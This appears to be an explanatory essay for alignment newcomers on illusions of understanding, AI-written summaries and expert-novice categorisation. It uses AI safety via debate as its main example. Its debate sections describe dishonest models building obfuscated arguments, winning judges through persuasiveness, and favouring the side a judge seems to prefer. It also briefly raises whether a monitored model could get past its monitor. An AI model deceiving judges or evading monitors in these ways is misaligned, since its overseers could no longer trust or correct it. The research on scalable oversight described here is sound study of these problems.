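Lower confidence is an improvement only if the lost confidence was unwarranted, and the evidence for that is weaker. Belief and knowledge were more closely related after the task (a correlation of .36, against .21 for those who only watched), but with about 90 students in each group, that gap could easily be chance. Some of the questions about belief also changed after the task, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. In a second experiment, students who applied the ideas to new cases lost more confidence than students who restated the video, but in neither group was belief significantly related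 to knowledge straight afterwards. Applying an agenda to a case that the summary does not cover looks like a good way for a newcomer to become less confident, but it may not show which agendas deserve less confidence.

### Summaries and explanations written by AI

Many newcomers have an AI model simplify papers for them, so it matters whether they understand as much as they otherwise would, and whether they can tell. The marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). People learned about a topic such as growing vegetables, from a language model like ChatGPT or through an ordinary web search, and then wrote advice on it. The language model users put in less effort and wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice, according to Melumad's article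 *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated the language model users' advice as less helpful and less trustworthy.

Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from a language model had shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when the core facts were the same. Their explanation is that people who follow links have to find and combine the sources themselves, whereas a language model does that for them. If so, the same problem could affect any good summary, including one by a human teacher. But the people who had used a language model also felt that they had learned less. They were right, at least in direction, which doesn't fit the idea that easy summaries always create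 false confidence. The experiments also measured learning mainly by the advice people wrote, which depends on effort as well as understanding. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so someone choosing a career in alignment has more reason to try than they did.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension directly in *RELAY*. Fifty Americans with no medical training read three expert-written plain-language summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalised summary. On average, they scored higher on comprehension with the chatbot (9.83 against 9.03); 27 people did better with it and 13 did worse. The experiment does not show that AI writes better summaries than experts, because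 everyone read the experts' summaries first and asking questions may have helped more than the AI's writing did.

The same readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including simplicity and how well the summary matched what they knew. But people who gave higher ratings did not score higher on comprehension, and the correlations were all between -.08 and .08. In a group of 50, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, but the ratings were clearly a poor guide to comprehension. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, though they rated the two about equally.

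Some researchers measure only people's sense of understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how a machine learning model had reached its decisions, with or without an explanation written by AI. On five-point scales, the explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, and they were most helpful to those who had seen the fewest such charts. People given explanations may well have understood more, but the researchers did not test this objectively, so it is unclear whether the added trust was justified. The result is relevant to newcomers who ask a chatbot to explain the figures in an interpretability paper and then find the paper more convincing.

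Measured learning varies a great deal between studies. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids based on language models and finds that they raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation. The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as very low and estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from clear harm to very large benefit. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who studied in the usual way.

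The details an AI leaves out may matter more than whether someone uses it. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, report an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI-written summary than from the original, possibly because the summary omitted important details. They also cite evidence that language models tend to state findings more generally than the source does. AI-written summaries are also not always easier to read. In *Not too long do read* (2025), several language models' very short summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than both the human-written summaries and the papers' own abstracts. Those scores come from readability formulas, which are mostly based on features such as word and sentence length, and newer models may write more plainly.

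### Reading one paper per agenda

No one has tested the easiness effect on summaries of alignment agendas, so the rest of this section is inference from medicine, climate science and physics. The effect should be most misleading where a summary is easy because its author has removed reasons for doubt. A page about a research agenda has little room for three things in particular:

- **Failed attempts.** A summary of interpretability may describe a mechanism that researchers found inside a model and omit the ones they looked for without success.
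- **Conditions.** A summary of AI control may say that monitoring and restrictions prevent serious damage, without adding that this depends on the model being unable to get around them.
- **Disputes among supporters.** A summary that presents identifying a model's goals as the aim of all interpretability research hides the researchers who expect less.

Leaving these out makes a page shorter, easier to read and probably more convincing. In the two studies reported in *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*, laypeople who recognised that a text's findings were tentative trusted the text less. If newcomers react the same way, they may favour one agenda because its summary left out the doubts, and mark down another because its author admitted them.

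A newcomer can find out how much of an opinion depended on the summary by reading one primary paper per agenda, written by people who work on it. Before starting, it helps to write down how promising the agenda seems from 1 to 7, how able one feels to judge that, and what would have to be true for the agenda to work. The assumptions, experiments and limitations are usually the most important parts of the paper. A newcomer who can't follow the mathematics can still find out what the researchers tested, on which models, and what they say they have not shown. If an AI model helps with the hard passages, the reader should check its account of the conditions against the paper, since such details are easily lost.

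Afterwards the reader rates the agenda again and gives a reason for any change. Suppose someone gave debate a 6 after the summary and a 4 after the paper. If the reason is that the judges in the experiments could check the debaters' claims against a text, and nobody will have such a text in the cases that matter, the reader has learned something about debate. If the only reason is that the paper was hard to read, the 6 should stand for now, because how easy or hard a text is to read is not evidence for or against the agenda. Difficult texts lowered agreement in the climate experiment too.

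Reading a paper on only one of the agendas would make the comparison worse, because the reader would know the weaknesses of that one and only the attractions of the others. A reader without time for five papers could read two, one on their favourite agenda and one on its closest rival. Their opinion of the favourite is the most likely to have been influenced by both an easy summary and an existing preference.

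One paper is still a small sample of an agenda. Its authors chose what to report, they usually want the approach to succeed, and references and technical detail can make a weak argument look strong. A disagreement between two supporters may not appear in either one's paper. Mentors can suggest a critical paper from someone who works on the same agenda. They could also follow the design of the 2012 experiments by giving one newcomer an argument for an agenda in plain words and another newcomer the same argument in technical language. If the two disagree about how promising the agenda is, they can compare their reasons and check whether either has one that does not depend on the wording.

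## Explaining an agenda step by step

Someone can read a good paper on a research agenda, remember its experiments and limitations, and still be unable to explain how the approach is supposed to work. Writing out an explanation is a quick way to check whether they can. Psychologists have used this task since 2002 to study the illusion of explanatory depth, and people usually rate their own understanding lower after doing it. Psychologists still disagree about what the lower rating means and whether the task changes anyone's opinions.

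### The original experiments

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). As Gaviria and Corredor (2024) set out in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the procedure went like this:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The examples described how a crossbow works.
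2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, saying how each step led to the next, and rated themselves again.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and rated themselves again.
5. They read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but the later ones found the same. Johnson and colleagues calculated from two of them that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49).

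Other researchers have since found the drop in larger groups. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 Colombian students how well they understood eight events in their country's recent history, and had each student explain one. Students' ratings of their understanding of that event then fell by about one point on the seven-point scale (d = 0.66). In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

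The size of the drop depends on the kind of knowledge. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that Rozenblit and Keil found a drop for devices and natural phenomena, but little or none for facts, procedures and narratives. People judged fairly well whether they could name a capital city, cook pasta or retell the plot of a film. One likely reason is that people know what a complete recipe looks like, whereas an explanation has no obvious end, and most people rarely have to give one. Newcomers to alignment can therefore probably tell whether they remember who proposed debate and what the debaters do, but they are more likely to misjudge whether they could explain why the honest debater should win.

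### Why people overrate their explanations

People often think they know how something works because they know what it is for. Rozenblit and Keil thought this confusion was only a small part of the illusion, because people also overrate their understanding of tides and earthquakes, which have no purpose. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested it more directly by asking 329 undergraduates how well they understood 41 devices. Half the students saw a picture of each device in one piece, and the other half saw its insides, such as a stapler taken apart into six pieces. Without having to explain anything, students gave average ratings of 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for opened ones. The spray bottle was the only device for which the type of picture made no difference.

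The opened devices may simply have shown students parts they didn't know about, so Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. Before rating a device, some students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about what things are for. Ratings averaged 4.84 with the mechanism statements, 5.10 with the purpose statements and 5.11 with no statements. This suggests that people think about purpose unless something prompts them to think about mechanism. But the effect was small, and the mechanism statements may just have lowered students' confidence because they were harder.

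Familiar parts can also make people feel that they understand something. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices whose parts are mostly visible. Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so some may really be easier to understand. A summary of debate can easily mislead readers in both ways, because it gives a clear purpose (supervising models that know more than their supervisors) and a few familiar parts (two debaters and a judge).

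Knowing that others understand something also seems to make people feel that they understand it better. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people read about made-up natural phenomena with no explanation of how they worked. They rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomenon, but only if the scientists' explanation was available to them rather than secret. A newcomer may likewise feel they understand the theory of debate better just from reading that a respected team has worked it out. AI models could make this worse, since they will explain almost anything on request. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as such help becomes easier to get.

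Another popular explanation is that thinking about something abstractly hides the gaps in our understanding of it. Körner and colleagues examined the studies behind this idea and found the evidence weak.

Some people are less prone to the illusion than others. In Gaviria and Corredor's experiment, ratings fell less among students who did better on three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and about half a point less among students who had taken a university course on Colombian history. Reading and writing explanations in a field may make people better judges of what they can explain, although experts have similar illusions. Both findings are correlations. When the researchers tried to make the illusion worse by giving students a memory task and a time limit, they found no significant direct effect.

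### What the lower rating measures

Trying to explain a zipper can lower people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things, such as snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, which reports three online experiments with 831 people in total. Each participant rated their understanding of six things, and those in the main groups then explained one of them and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the things they had not explained as well as for the one they had. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, but their ratings of everything else fell. The usual interpretation, that people notice what they don't know about the thing they are explaining and correct their rating of it, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

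Part of the drop also has nothing to do with explaining. In the last two experiments, some participants copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings also fell the second time, though in the second experiment the drop was only about half as large as among people who had explained something. People may take being asked the same question twice as a hint that their first answer was too high. First ratings on scales like these also tend to be high.

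Wilson raises the possibility that the drop is due to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people are tested again. This is unlikely, because regression would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones. It would lower the average only if the experimenters had picked items that people had rated highly.

Ratings might also fall because people change their minds about what "understanding" means. Someone who gave zippers a 6 because they can use one may realise, when asked to explain how a zipper works, that the researchers meant something more demanding. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told everyone at the start to think about whether they could explain the causal chain. Ratings still fell, so this change in meaning is probably not the full explanation.

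Some evidence suggests that people do respond to the quality of what they have written. Wilson reports earlier work with Marsh in which the number of causal links in an explanation helped predict how far the rating fell. But Wilson's own experiments also support a more general loss of confidence. Participants explained six of twelve devices, and their ratings fell even further for the other six, however good or bad their explanations were. A week later the effect had partly lasted, even for devices they had never seen in the experiment.

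A general loss of confidence may still be justified, since someone who overrated their understanding of one device has probably overrated their understanding of others. But because the loss is general, a newcomer's self-rating doesn't reliably show which agenda they understand least. Someone who feels less sure that they understand debate after explaining it would probably feel less sure about AI control too, even without trying to explain it.

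The written explanation is better evidence than the self-rating because someone else can check it. Körner and colleagues had five trained students grade the participants' explanations on the same seven-point scale the participants had used to rate themselves. A mentor could grade a newcomer's explanation of an agenda in the same way and compare the grade with the newcomer's self-rating. A full explanation should also give the mentor more evidence than the keywords and short summaries that Dutch teachers misjudged, though nobody has tested this with alignment.

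### Whether explaining changes opinions

Finding gaps in their understanding might also moderate newcomers' opinions. The best-known evidence for this is *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013). In the first of its three experiments, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained in detail how two of the policies would work, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

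The researchers measured how extreme each position was by its distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. The average fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among people who stated their position both before and after explaining. People might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after explaining badly, so another group stated their position only afterwards. That group averaged 1.19.

A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Explaining again made positions more moderate, but listing reasons did not change them. The researchers suggest that reasons can come from values or hearsay and don't require much knowledge. In the third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Among those who had started with strong views, fewer donated after explaining how the policy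 works than after listing reasons.

The effect on opinions has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second and third experiments with 1,054 people, about five times as many as in the originals. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions were no more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, the public replication record for the 2013 paper, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

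Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, returned to the question with Vives in 2022. They argued that explaining a policy can moderate a view that depends on the policy's consequences, but not one that rests on a protected value, which a person refuses to trade off. Whether debate will work is a question about consequences, so on this account explaining how debate works could moderate a newcomer's opinion of it. A conviction that nobody should build powerful AI at all may be a protected value, and the same explanation would be unlikely to change it. Still, they drew this distinction after failed replications, so it needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

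Explaining may do more to make people willing to listen to experts. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who had tried to explain an economic issue moved further towards the consensus view when it came from professional economists than when it came from the public. People who had not explained anything did not show this difference. Explaining an unrelated topic, how a helicopter takes off, had the same effect. For a newcomer, this suggests writing the explanation before talking to an experienced researcher.

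Arguing for an agenda is different from explaining it, and may make opinions more extreme. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed earlier findings that people hold beliefs more strongly after justifying them, although Fernbach and colleagues had found no such change overall. A mentor who wants a newcomer to stay open-minded should probably ask "How is this supposed to work?" before "Why do you favour it?"

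### From a summary of debate to its mechanism

Someone who has read a summary of AI safety via debate might explain it like this. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides who won. It is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, so the honest model tends to win, and people can supervise models that know more than they do.

That is a fair description of the proposal, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published in 2018. But the description mostly covers the proposal's purpose and some of its parts, and doesn't explain the main causal claim, that lies are harder to defend.

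A fuller explanation starts with the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formally represents what people really want as a function that is hard for them to compute and easy for an AI, so the judge cannot work out the right answer alone. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and developers who need many verdicts would probably use a model for most of them.

Training then rewards whichever model the judge picks, whether or not its answer is true, so both models learn to say whatever wins. Debate therefore produces honest models only if honesty is the best way to win.

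A typical reader of summaries probably stops about here. This is a guess based on BlueDot's interviews about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where few people got past the outline. The next step is to explain why honesty should win, and repeating that lies are hard to defend doesn't explain it.

Adding up invoices illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a dishonest model gives a false total for 1,000 invoices, and the judge has time to add only ten numbers at a time. The honest model asks for the subtotals of ten batches of 100. If these don't add up to the total, the judge sees the error immediately. If they do, at least one subtotal must be false, and the honest model points to it. The dishonest model then has to divide that batch into ten smaller ones, and the judge repeats the check. If the dishonest model isn't caught earlier, the judge eventually adds up ten actual invoices and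 finds that their subtotal is wrong. The judge has done at most three short sums without looking at the other 990 invoices. A million invoices would take at most six.

Exposing a lie should be easier than telling one, because the liar has to keep every part of the story consistent, while the honest model only has to find one false part.

Irving and colleagues made the general argument with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. For some problems, an AI can prove its answer by giving the judge something easy to check, such as values that make a long logical formula true. Debate can handle harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge who makes only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it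 takes.

This result assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. A proof that honesty would win doesn't show that training will produce a model that plays honestly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

### When exposing a lie is not easier

In the invoice example, the honest model could find the false subtotal by adding up the batches. But a dishonest model can build an argument with hundreds of plausible steps in which neither model can find the false step. The honest model may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem.

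Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One model divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it no longer has to identify the flaw. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, as long as the problem is stable. Stable roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

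The guarantee holds only on average, and it uses a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work did. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, with a guarantee that holds even in the worst case. It also restores the original, stronger notion of equilibrium, under which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what the opponent does. But neither protocol helps with a question that is not stable, and it may be hard to know whether a real question is stable.

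The judge may also make a mistake, or prefer the more fluent speaker, if the last step is to decide whether an experiment was well designed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that a lying model can win a debate by being more convincing than the truthful one.

The evidence on whether lying puts a model at a disadvantage is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which is encouraging for debate. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments that went against the model's beliefs got higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. When the models took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Models also tended to prefer the side the judge seemed likely to favour, rather than the one they believed.

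Several experiments have measured whether debate makes judges more accurate:

| Experiment | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with differing beliefs about COVID-19, and AI models imitating them | Debate beat advice from a single AI, with a gain of 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People and weaker AI models | People became more accurate; for the models, effects ranged from significant gains to losses |

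In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, while people were right 70.1% of the time. This suggests that AI judges can do well, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that we can't rely on them to do so.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in a setting closer to its intended use, as a way to decide which answers training should reward, and reports that it helped. The paper also describes earlier work that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the model, but all four did worse as the model grew stronger. This decline matters because debate is meant for models much stronger than their judges.

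*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* adds that most of the positive findings come from experiments in which the debaters could see a reference text and the judge could not. In those experiments the judge lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting the text. A person supervising a very capable model is probably closer to a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

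*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a model could follow all the rules and argue truthfully but still reveal information in the transcript that it shouldn't. A summary that treats honesty as the only goal would leave out this risk.

### Trying it on rival agendas

To use the task on research agendas, a newcomer can pick their favourite agenda and its closest rival and rate how well they understand each from 1 to 7. They then write, without looking anything up, how each is supposed to work, starting from what the developers do and ending with a safer model. As with reading papers, explaining only one would make the comparison unfair.

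After each step of an explanation, it helps to ask what causes the next one. Someone who has read only a summary of AI control might say that a monitor watches the model and stops dangerous actions. The missing steps include what the monitor can see, what happens when it flags something, and why the model couldn't learn to get past it. A diagnostic question, like the one in Rozenblit and Keil's fourth step, can then test the whole explanation. For debate, one could ask who wins if the honest model correctly judges that a conclusion is false but can't identify which step is wrong. A newcomer who answers that the honest model wins because lies are easy to expose is repeating a slogan without accounting for the obfuscated argument problem.

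The last step in the original procedure was to read an expert's explanation, and this is where alignment differs most from zippers. An expert can say exactly how a zipper works, but an expert's explanation of why debate ought to work still contains open questions. A newcomer who can't fill in a step should therefore check a primary paper to see whether anyone can. If they don't know why a false total must contain a false part, half an hour's reading will probably fix that. But nobody yet knows whether training would reliably produce an honest debater, and more reading won't settle it. That open question is a reason to be less confident that debate will work, whereas gaps in the newcomer's own knowledge are only a reason to hold off on an opinion until they have filled them.

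## Comparing how novices and experts organise a field

Someone who can explain debate and AI control step by step still has to work out how the two relate to each other and to other alignment agendas. Agendas that look different may rest on the same assumption and could fail together if it is false. Others may have little in common despite looking similar. In several fields, experienced people are more likely than beginners to group problems by their underlying principle, although the best-known experiment on this has been hard to replicate.

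### From chess positions to physics problems

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon argued that strong chess players remember positions well because they have stored many familiar arrangements of pieces. *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) reports that, typically, an expert who sees a position from a real game for five to ten seconds can put back about 90% of its 25 or so pieces, while a novice manages 20 to 25%. When experimenters place the pieces at random, experts do no better than novices. Experts remember a familiar arrangement as a single unit, or chunk, and a random board has no familiar arrangements, so their advantage comes from knowing chess rather than from a better general memory.

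Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, looked for a similar difference in how people see physics problems. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone sorted 24 textbook problems, three from each of eight chapters, into groups by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they had to judge the method without working out the answer. They then sorted the problems again and explained their groups.

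| | Doctoral students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Share of problems in a person's four largest groups | 80% | 74% |
| Time for the first sort | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time for the second sort | 4.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

Apart from the time they took at first, the undergraduates and doctoral students look much the same in these figures. Both produced nearly the same groups the second time, so the undergraduates were not sorting at random. But they differed in which problems they put together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the doctoral students paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved with the conservation of energy, and six paired two that require Newton's second law.

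Chi and colleagues concluded that the novices sorted problems by surface features (what a problem mentions) and the experts by deep structure (the principle that governs its solution). This may explain why the experts were slower, since finding the principle takes more thought than noticing a pulley. The split was not complete, as two experts had a group for springs and two novices had one for momentum principles.

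In a second study, the researchers wrote or chose 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. The results come from four people:

- A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted by object, with groups such as "rotation", "spring" and "inclined plane".
- A fourth-year physics student used laws but divided them by object, so that force problems with springs were separate from force problems with inclined planes.
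- A graduate student sorted by three laws, but put four problems under a different law from the one the researchers had in mind.
- A professor differed from the researchers on one problem.

Four people are too few to test an idea well, though they can illustrate it. The professor had also already spent a lot of time working out how to solve the same problems for another task.

The novice also had a group called "conservation of energy", containing two problems that mention energy but depend mainly on the conservation of momentum. The researchers had included them to see whether the wording would mislead people. Newcomers to alignment could easily make the same mistake. A summary may use the word "oversight" throughout, and a reader may group the agenda it describes with other oversight agendas without checking whether they face the same difficulty.

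Experts also knew when a principle applies. In a third study, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they could about topics such as inclined planes. One novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and friction, and mentioned the conservation of energy only in passing. The experts named laws they could use and the conditions for using them, for example that mechanical energy is conserved if the plane is smooth. When eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was, the two groups chose largely the same words. The graduate students apparently inferred more from those words, for example that no outside force was acting.

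### How well the physics result has held up

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer say in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) that attempts to repeat the experiment fail more often than they succeed. They rely on an informal survey of physics education researchers because failed attempts tend not to get published. Kortemeyer still called the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate" in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025).

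The choice of problems seems to be a large part of the trouble. Wolf and colleagues describe a replication by Veldhuis with 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook problems, one of which imitated the 1981 set. In two further sets, every problem had exactly one object and one law. The professors sorted these by law, while the novices sorted them in a more complicated way than by object.

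Wolf and colleagues then had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems. Most of the variation in how people sorted them had nothing to do with expertise. Some people, called stackers, made a few large piles and often put a problem in more than one, while others, called spreaders, preferred to start a new pile. A smaller part of the variation separated professors from novices, but only when the analysis took account of which problems people had put together. In *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (2012), the same researchers report that a surprisingly small number of carefully chosen problems can distinguish experts from novices. Wolf found that the problems need to come from many chapters, require different kinds of solution and be easy.

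This narrows the original finding without making it false. Experts can sort by principle when the material allows it, and some sets of problems show this much better than others. When a newcomer sorts the agendas on a reading list, the result could therefore look expert or inexpert partly because of the list. Personality may matter too, as *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models* (2025) found with 160 people.

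A study of larger classes also found more overlap between beginners and advanced students than the 1981 figures suggest. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh (2011) asked 403 students in three introductory classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors to group 25 problems. They rated a group as good if it was based on the principles needed to solve the problems. Students on a calculus-based course put an average of 34% of the problems in good groups, compared with 19% for students on an algebra-based course who sorted the same set. Many of the calculus students did as well as graduate students, who would have counted as experts in 1981. The professors did much better than the graduate students.

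One class sorted a set that included the only seven problems known to survive from the 1981 experiment. For those seven, 19% of the students used inclined planes as a category, compared with half of the original novices, of whom there were only eight. In the same class, 31% used energy principles and 44% used linear kinematics, which none of the original novices had used. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have forgotten some of their physics by the time they took part. Physics teaching may also have changed in response to the 1981 paper.

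Surface features affect experts too. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on deep structure to judge whether two problems would have similar solutions, but did worse when the problems looked alike on the surface. Among novices with the same amount of experience, those who relied more on principles also solved problems better. This is some evidence that how people sort problems is related to how well they solve them, but it doesn't show that learning to sort differently would improve anyone's problem solving.

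### Fields where experts disagree

Physicists broadly agree on how to solve introductory mechanics problems, so researchers can call one way of sorting them better than another. But physicists sometimes disagree even about these problems. Mason and Singh decided against repeating the second 1981 study because it had classified problems with two valid solutions by the more elegant one, and the professors they consulted could not agree whether elegance should count.

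The disagreement is greater in quantum mechanics. For *Categorization of Quantum Mechanics Problems by Professors and Students* (2016), Lin and Singh asked six professors and 22 students to sort 20 problems. Three of the professors then scored everyone's groups without knowing whose they were. They rated the professors' sorts higher overall, but no professor came close to a perfect average, and the scorers sometimes preferred other people's groups to their own. Two of them didn't want to call any group "good" or "poor", though nobody had minded doing so for introductory physics. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Patterns of Student Reasoning Difficulties* (2015), student scores ranged from extremely low to close to the professors'.

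The professors also accepted some groups based on objects. A "hydrogen atom" group scored fairly well because physicists use the hydrogen atom as a model for many other systems, but an "infinite square well" group scored badly. Most professors who made a group like "hydrogen atom" also put the same problems in a group based on method. Some compared this to changing the zoom on a lens. In an advanced field, an expert may sort the same material in several ways, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which groups are superficial.

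Policy problems are even further from textbook physics. In 1983 Voss and two colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to increase crop production after several poor years. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, by Schunn and Anderson, summarises the study. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who worked on other regions, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. According to the summary, both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time working out what the problem was, then offered a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates mostly skipped this step and listed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists gave long chains of argument for their solutions.

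The chemists were accomplished scientists, but they approached the problem much as the undergraduates did. A machine learning professor who has read about alignment for a month might do the same, going straight to a list of techniques before asking what each one is supposed to fix. The study describes how specialists argue, but nobody tried their plans on Soviet farms, so it doesn't show whether their long arguments were right.

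Some skills carry over between neighbouring fields. In a 1999 study, Schunn and Anderson asked four psychologists who studied memory, six psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates to investigate why people remember things better when they space out their study sessions. Participants chose between two theories by designing experiments on a computer, which simulated the results with a model of memory.

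All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their experiments, as did 64% of the undergraduates with above-median maths scores and 6% of the rest. Many students seem to have varied whatever was at the top left of the screen. More than a third of the students justified their conclusion about at least one theory purely by opinion, even though they had just run experiments on it. None of the psychologists did this.

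The memory researchers also knew, for example, that results often depend on the type of memory test, so they varied the type of test more often than the other psychologists did. All four worked out that one of the theories was wrong, while far fewer of the others did. The students were more willing than the psychologists to accept the other theory because they were less likely to notice the results that didn't fit it.

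Schunn and Anderson describe a similar pattern in an earlier study by Schraagen, who asked people to design research on what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in sensory psychology, and their designs were logical but often unlikely to work for practical reasons. Newcomers to alignment with research experience elsewhere are probably in the same position, in that they may be good at asking what result would distinguish two agendas but not know which experiments others have tried or why a reasonable one would fail. Both studies were small, though, and the memory experiment, unlike alignment, had a correct answer built in.

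### When an early simplification gets in the way

An ill-structured domain is a field in which cases differ widely and no fixed set of rules settles the questions. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988), in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, add that a typical case involves several concepts, which combine differently even in cases with the same name. They studied medical students who had been introduced to biology and now needed to apply it to patients. Alignment seems at least as ill-structured as medicine. Whether monitoring works may depend on the model's abilities, the task, the monitor and the information the model has about the monitor, and the next system may differ on all of these.

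The medical students held many misconceptions even though they had been exposed to the correct information. Spiro and colleagues trace most of these to oversimplification. Students treated parts that affect each other as independent, changing processes as fixed, and one theory or analogy as if it covered everything. For example, a common analogy for how muscle fibres produce force compares them to a rowing crew. It shows that many small parts pull, but it misrepresents how they move and leaves out what limits the length of a fibre. The researchers propose adding more analogies, each chosen to correct the last. A turnbuckle shows the movement better, and a woven finger trap, which tightens as it lengthens, shows the limit.

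In a later report on this research, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, conclude that what helps early in learning often hinders it later. Their main example is analogy, which makes a subject easier to grasp at first but can later prevent a fuller understanding. They also found that small misunderstandings reinforced one another and grew into larger ones that were hard to correct.

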